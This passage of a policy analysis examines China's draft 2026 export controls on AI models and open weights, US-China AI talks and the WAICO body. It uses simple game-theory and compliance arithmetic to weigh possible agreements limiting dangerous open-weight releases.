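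The draft would also control models according to their training data. It would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a legal category for data that affects national security and the foundations of the economy. It would restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would also ban exports of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These rules protect Chinese secrets, which few openly released models are likely to contain.

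### Why publishing is easier than selling a copy

A restricted model normally needs an export licence, but the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences and other conveniences for open-source releases, so a company could in most cases export as soon as it declared the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted but that future open releases could get automatic licences.

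How a company reaches its foreign users therefore matters more than how strong its model is.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
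| Paid access through an app, website or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Small version that runs on a user's device | Not a technology export |

Under the draft controls, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a new 3-trillion-parameter model privately in a bank in Jakarta, but would get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everybody, including the bank. This difference makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but more sense as industrial policy. A private transfer can move valuable technology to one foreign company, while publication also helps Chinese developers and brings the publisher attention.

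The American licensing rule that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025 used the same figure of 10²⁶ FLOP but excluded published weights. China's draft would bring new open releases under the licensing system but allow them.

It is less clear whether the controls would apply when a Chinese company trains a model abroad. According to the spokesperson, the key question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The weights of a model trained on rented processors in Malaysia are already outside the country, although the methods and some of the data probably came from China. Companies that rent much of their computing abroad would have reason to argue that publishing such weights is not an export.

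### Malicious code and software flaws

The ministry treats some cyber tools much more strictly. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it, which helps the code escape detection. It would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use malicious-code tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and linked the ban to keeping AI under human control.

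These categories would be easy to apply to a program built only for hacking but are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 writes ordinary software, and testers have also used it to build working attacks. Its weights were public when the ministries issued their draft and were still downloadable six days later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The model would be exempt as technology already in the public domain.

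How officials classify the next such model could decide whether China allows its release. If they count it as a large model, it is at most restricted and gets an automatic licence. If they count it as technology for generating malicious code, China prohibits the export and no licence is available. Officials could therefore stop a release by reinterpreting the catalogue, without rewriting it.

The draft rules for flaw-finding tools are also odd. The draft would restrict these tools rather than ban them, so the promise of automatic licences for open-source AI, taken literally, would cover them. A company could then publish such a tool openly more easily than it could sell one to a single foreign security firm. There is a case for this, since defenders need these tools as much as attackers do, but it fits badly with the ministry's stated fear of uncontrolled spread.

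### Protection or a gate

The draft can be read as protecting open releases. In the summer, officials had considered limiting open models, but the draft gives them easier terms than almost any other transfer of advanced AI. It is also milder than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for frontier models. A written rule may also protect companies from informal objections. Before October, a company had no published policy to cite when an official objected to a release.

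Catherine Thorbecke disagrees in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argues that Beijing is using the licensing system to make clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

The choice of an automatic licence favours Thorbecke's reading. The ministry left paid online access and already public technology outside the controls. It could have done the same for new open releases, but it classed them as exports that need a licence. Officials who wanted to stop a particular model would then have an application to refuse and a legal basis for refusing it. The spokesperson's promise applies only "basically", which leaves room for exceptions. The ministry also plans to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology changes.

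The draft controls would add less to Beijing's power than they appear to, because it could already stop any Chinese company from publishing weights. They would give it advance notice of releases and a way to hold back one model without frightening the whole industry. They might also give it some bargaining power, because foreign companies that build on Chinese models want the next version.

Open weights may not have been the main target. The registration duty covers changes of ownership such as the sale of Manus to Meta, and most of the controls fall on private transfers, chip designs and sensitive data. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, says the catalogue can keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. A government with that aim has to list large models, and must then exempt open releases if it wants them to continue.

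Both readings are probably correct. Beijing wants today's releases to continue, which explains the automatic licences, and it wants the power to stop a later one, which explains the licence requirement. The registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax fit either reading, because automatic licences let releases proceed just as they would without a licence requirement. A refusal, or a final catalogue that made automatic licences depend on a security review, would be much more informative.

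### What might make Beijing close it

Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

He thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger. Chinese platforms are monitored, and developers also build some political discipline into the weights. If discontent ever became strong enough to overwhelm the state's repression, it would threaten the Communist Party with or without AI.

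Cyberattacks are a more plausible reason. In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 within weeks, and officials allowed it. This supports his argument that a model's ability alone may not be enough to make them block its release. American agencies could already break into Chinese systems, so a stronger open model changes the form of that threat more than its size. The model matters most for attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better model. Webster says such attackers may or may not exist.

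A disaster that people blamed on a Chinese model could have more influence than any test score. Webster compares the likely damage to China's reputation with the accusations it faced over Covid. The break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model, came only weeks before the October draft. But the break-ins were much smaller than the catastrophe Webster has in mind, and they can't have started the policy, because the ministry had been discussing limits since June.

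Someone could also use a model to help develop a new pathogen or chemical weapon. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration might alarm the leadership. But officials could respond without banning open releases, for instance by making developers remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the material would work better for open weights, because users can easily undo refusal training.

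Chinese officials may also believe they have time to wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies are about six months ahead and will probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. Webster accepts that a major incident could make officials stop the most advanced releases while letting companies publish weaker models.

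Companies might also choose to stop publishing the weights of their best models. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its paid service, probably for commercial reasons, but it published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. A start-up that gains enough customers and computing power could withhold its best weights and not go back to publishing them.

Waiting for an American accident before restricting exports has a weakness, because export controls can't recall models that are already public. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave Beijing a warning about five months before the GLM-5.3 weights were released, and Beijing still allowed the release. Officials would also have to know what a model can do before its developer publishes it, but test results are not among the main items on the October registration form, which are the parties, the country,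 the technology, its use and its price.

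## Agreements that could limit dangerous open releases

China achieves little by blocking the release of a dangerous model if an American company publishes a similar one a month later, and the United States has the same problem with Chinese companies. Each government would have more reason to block such releases if it could count on the other to do the same. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 after a first round in 2024, but nothing they have announced so far limits the publication of model weights.

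### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators took over from the diplomats and science officials who had led the 2024 round, and an analysis from Fudan University predicted that they would concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. Asia Times reported that by July the planned topics were the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property.

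China and the US held their first AI talks in September during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). During the visit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control.

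The summit still produced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a promise to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for their term for AI. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said China had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

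In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is the part of the talks most relevant to open weights. A week later, officials still had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

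After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons.

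Economic rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan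 University (2026).

WAICO is a poor place to negotiate limits on open models. The United States is not a member, and of the founders named here, only China has developers near the frontier of AI. China also designed the organisation to spread AI. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly", and its planned work included sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. WAICO could be more useful later if Washington and Beijing agreed on a rule and wanted dozens of other governments to apply it to local hosting sites and data centres.

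### Easy to see, impossible to undo

The 1963 nuclear test ban shows what is unusual about bargaining over model weights. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from far away, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The treaty still helped, because each cancelled test meant less fallout.

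An open release is even easier to detect than an atmospheric nuclear test, since it is meant to be seen. But a holdout does more damage to an agreement on releases than to a test ban. If four countries withhold a dangerous model and a fifth publishes an equally capable one, people in all five can download it. If the fifth country's best developer is a year behind, the agreement still delays publication of such a model by a year.

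An agreement on open releases has to prevent breaches because a country can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas it can dismantle excess missiles to return to compliance with an arms treaty. The main way to prevent a breach is to make sure the country wouldn't gain from it.

### A game played every year

Suppose two countries each have a dangerous new model ready every year. If both hold back, each gets 3 points of benefit that year. If only one publishes, it gets 5 from new customers and prestige, and the other gets 0. If both publish, each gets 1, because neither stands out and both suffer from the misuse. In a single year, a country does better by publishing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

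The calculation changes if the choice returns every year and each country threatens to publish from then on if the other does so once. Let *v* be the value a government places today on a payoff of 1 next year. Permanent restraint is worth

3 + 3*v* + 3*v*² + … = 3 / (1 − *v*),

while publishing now is worth

5 + *v* + *v*² + … = 5 + *v* / (1 − *v*).

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*v*, which means *v* is at least 0.5. Both countries therefore hold back if they value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

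| Value of next year's payoff compared with this year's | Restraint is worth | Publishing now is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 15 | 9 |

If one country publishes a dangerous model, the other can respond by publishing its own next model, ending cooperation on testing or imposing trade penalties. The threat of these responses can affect only future releases, because the first model stays in circulation. Trade penalties may be a more believable threat than publishing another dangerous model, which would add to the harm in the retaliating country.

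Because punishment comes later, it deters only governments that expect the contest to last. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's but sees only a 60% chance that the contest will still matter by then. It effectively values next year's payoff at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of this year's, which is just too low for the threat of punishment to deter it. Leaders who expect somebody to win the AI race soon are therefore bad partners for this kind of agreement, even if they are generally patient.

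Quick detection helps. If a country could hide its breach for a year, it would collect 5 twice before the other side responded, and the necessary value would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. A country could hide a transfer of weights to an ally, or a breach of a training limit that inspectors could not check. The other side would see an open release almost immediately, although testers may need some days to establish that the model is dangerous.

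### Unequal gains and unequal powers

A limit on open releases would probably hurt China more than the United States, although the example treats them alike. The leading American companies mostly sell closed models, while Chinese start-ups use open ones to win foreign customers. If a country gets *r* a year from mutual restraint, and the other payoffs stay the same, it needs a *v* of at least (5 − *r*) / 4. If restraint is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, the United States needs 0.25 and China needs 0.75. If the United States could transfer 1 a year to China, both would again need 0.5.

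More advanced chips would be an obvious thing for Washington to offer China in exchange for limits on open releases, but it is moving away from offering them. Bessent said that the H200 remains the best chip China may buy and that China has ordered few of them while it develops its own, according to AsiaOne. Washington might find it easier to offer access to American tools for finding and fixing software flaws, since this would protect Chinese banks without helping Chinese companies train larger models.

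Beijing also has more power than Washington to keep a promise about open weights. It can already stop a Chinese company from publishing them, with or without its proposed licensing system, whereas an American law against publishing weights would be challenged on free-speech grounds. A president could promise restraint in good faith and then lose in court. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for legislation, or at least for signed commitments from the few American companies that could break the agreement.

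### Five countries for three years

An agreement becomes more fragile as more countries join it. If each of five countries has a 95% chance of complying in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is 77% over one year (0.95⁵) and 46% over three years (0.95¹⁵).

| Countries in the agreement | All comply for three years at 95% each a year | At 99% each a year |
|---|---|---|
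| 2 | 74% | 94% |
| 5 | 46% | 86% |
| 10 | 21% | 74% |

For an agreement among five countries to have a 90% chance of lasting three years, each country would need a 99.3% chance of complying every year. Few treaties can be relied on to achieve that level of compliance.

Assuming that countries break agreements independently probably makes the result too pessimistic. Countries tend to break agreements for related reasons, such as a trade war or a sudden technical advance, so their breaches may fall in the same years. If each country is still 95% reliable on average, that would leave more years in which nobody breaks the agreement.

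An agreement that eventually fails can still be worth having, because a breach in the third year would not undo the repairs that defenders had made in the first two. If each of the five countries had a 95% chance of complying each year, the agreement would last an average of 3.4 full years before the first breach, compared with the roughly five months that Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos on its own. The 95% figure is invented, and the real one might be much lower.

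The table also supports an agreement among only a few countries. Only countries whose companies can build a dangerous model need to promise not to publish one, and for now that mostly means the United States and China. France, the home of Mistral, could become important too. Adding 30 countries that have no such developer would do little to strengthen a ban, though they would matter for rules on hosting.

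### Comparing the proposals

Negotiators could limit all open models above some size or amount of training. Such a rule would be simple to write, but it would block many useful models and miss small dangerous ones. The narrower proposals below differ in how much each side gives up and how much a holdout could undermine them.

| Proposal | What each side gains | Can others detect a breach? | What a holdout could do |
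|---|---|---|---|
| No open release of models that greatly help people make biological weapons | Protection from a danger that crosses borders, at little commercial cost | Yes, by testing the published model | Publish an equal model and defeat the ban |
| The same ban for cyberattacks | Safer networks, but lost sales and fewer tools for its own hackers | Partly, because attack and repair use the same skills | The same, with a large commercial reward |
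| Shared tests before release | Early warning of what the other side's models can do | Yes, by rerunning the tests on the public weights | Publish without testing |
| A delay of a few months before publication | Time to repair software | Yes, from the dates | Publish first and make the delay pointless |
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers | Fewer casual misusers | Partly, through inspections and trial purchases | Host the files or rent out the processors |

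Companies would give up the least under a ban limited to open models that help with dangerous pathogens. Customers rarely pay for that help, and developers can remove much of the relevant material from the training data and still sell a good programming assistant. If this lowers the payoff from 5 to 3.5 for a country that publishes while others hold back, governments will keep holding back as long as they value next year's payoff at least a fifth as much as this year's. Some medical researchers would lose a useful free tool, but developers could still give them supervised access to a closed version.

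The United States and China have both joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. A ban on publishing models would be easier to check than a ban on work in secret laboratories. The two governments would first have to agree on a test for which models are too dangerous to publish, which is awkward because a detailed test reveals what each side considers dangerous.

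A ban is less suited to cyber dangers than to biological ones. A model that finds flaws in software is usually good at writing and repairing software, which is what many customers pay for. Both governments also break into foreign computers and may want companies to keep improving these skills. A permanent ban would deny defenders the best open tools. A delay suits cyber dangers better because software companies can repair many flaws in a few months, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen can take much longer.

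Under a delay agreement, a developer would give selected defenders early access before publishing the model's weights. Companies might tolerate this if they could sell access in the meantime. Even three months is a real sacrifice for a start-up with too few processors to serve all its customers, because leading models lose their share of revenue quickly. But a company that breaks a three-month delay gains only three months, so a modest penalty could deter it.

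Any such delay would need to end if someone else released an equally dangerous model, since waiting would no longer protect much. The agreement should define "equally dangerous" by a fixed test. If each country could compare its model with the latest foreign release, the safeguards could weaken step by step, as in the company policies that take competitors' behaviour into account.

Shared testing is the proposal closest to what the two governments already discuss. British and American government testers published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the timing can work. Testing also raises fewer secrecy problems for open models than for closed ones, because a developer about to publish its weights gives away little by showing them to a foreign laboratory first. If a company submits a false report, anyone with the hardware can expose it by rerunning the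 tests after the weights are published. However, a test does not stop a release unless the governments have agreed what to do about a bad result.

An agreement could require hosting sites to remove a model that fails an agreed test, and cloud companies to check who rents enough processors to run it. Persistent users would still find copies elsewhere, so these measures would mainly affect casual attackers, who mattered most to the case for controlled access in Commey's model. Checks on cloud customers will become less effective as large models run on cheaper equipment.

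### Would controls protect the leading companies?

An agreement that blocked open releases would protect the income of closed-model developers, because competitors could no longer give away similar models. Chinese officials already describe American export controls in similar terms, as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Under such an agreement, users in poorer countries could lose an affordable model while the dangerous ability remained for sale in richer ones.

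This is a serious objection to a general limit on strong open models. It also applies to delays, because a closed model would face one fewer competitor for a few months. It is much weaker against a narrow biological rule, since a company could remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring closed models to be tested as strictly as open ones. Both kinds would have to meet the same limit on how much help an ordinary user could get. The limit would still be harder for open models to meet because users can remove their safeguards, but that difference comes from a real danger. Companies of any size should also be able to pass the test, so governments might have to pay for the testing.

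### Would an agreement bind only those who obey?

The opposite complaint is that criminals will not sign an agreement and a rival government may cheat. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators were also suspicious. They thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared it was losing, and they expected more American controls whatever happened.

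Hardly any criminals can train a leading model, so they depend on the models that a small number of companies publish. If those companies obey a rule against dangerous open releases, the rule also restricts criminals who would never obey it themselves, at least until somebody steals or leaks the weights. The agreement would also need a rule for leaks, because a government could otherwise arrange one and deny responsibility. It could treat every leak as a release unless the developer's country showed that the developer had protected the weights properly.

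Cheating by governments is a stronger reason for caution, but how much it matters depends on what a country loses by complying while its rival cheats. A country that submits a model for testing when its rival doesn't loses a few days, whereas a country that cancels a profitable release loses customers permanently if its rival publishes. Countries that barely trust each other can therefore start with obligations like testing.

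### What could survive continued rivalry

A broad limit on strong open models would probably fail if the United States keeps its chip controls, Chinese companies keep undercutting American prices and the dispute over distillation continues. China would be giving up one of its companies' best ways to compete while the United States kept its advantage in chips. A permanent cyber ban would probably fail too, because both sides would have much to gain by evading it.

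Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers could survive most easily, since a country benefits from stopping casual attackers at home even if its rival does nothing. Shared tests are also realistic, because they let both sides spot a danger early, and neither has to trust the other's word once the weights are public. A ban on publishing models with serious biological dangers is the next most realistic, provided the two governments can agree on the test. A short delay in releasing models that are very good at cyberattacks is less likely to last. It could work while the leading open developers were all in the two countries, but it would end when a developer elsewhere caught up.

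The incident channel could support these measures without a new treaty. Washington and Beijing still have to decide which events require an alert. One of these could be the planned publication of any model that fails an agreed biological test. The warning would have to come early enough for the other government to object before the release.
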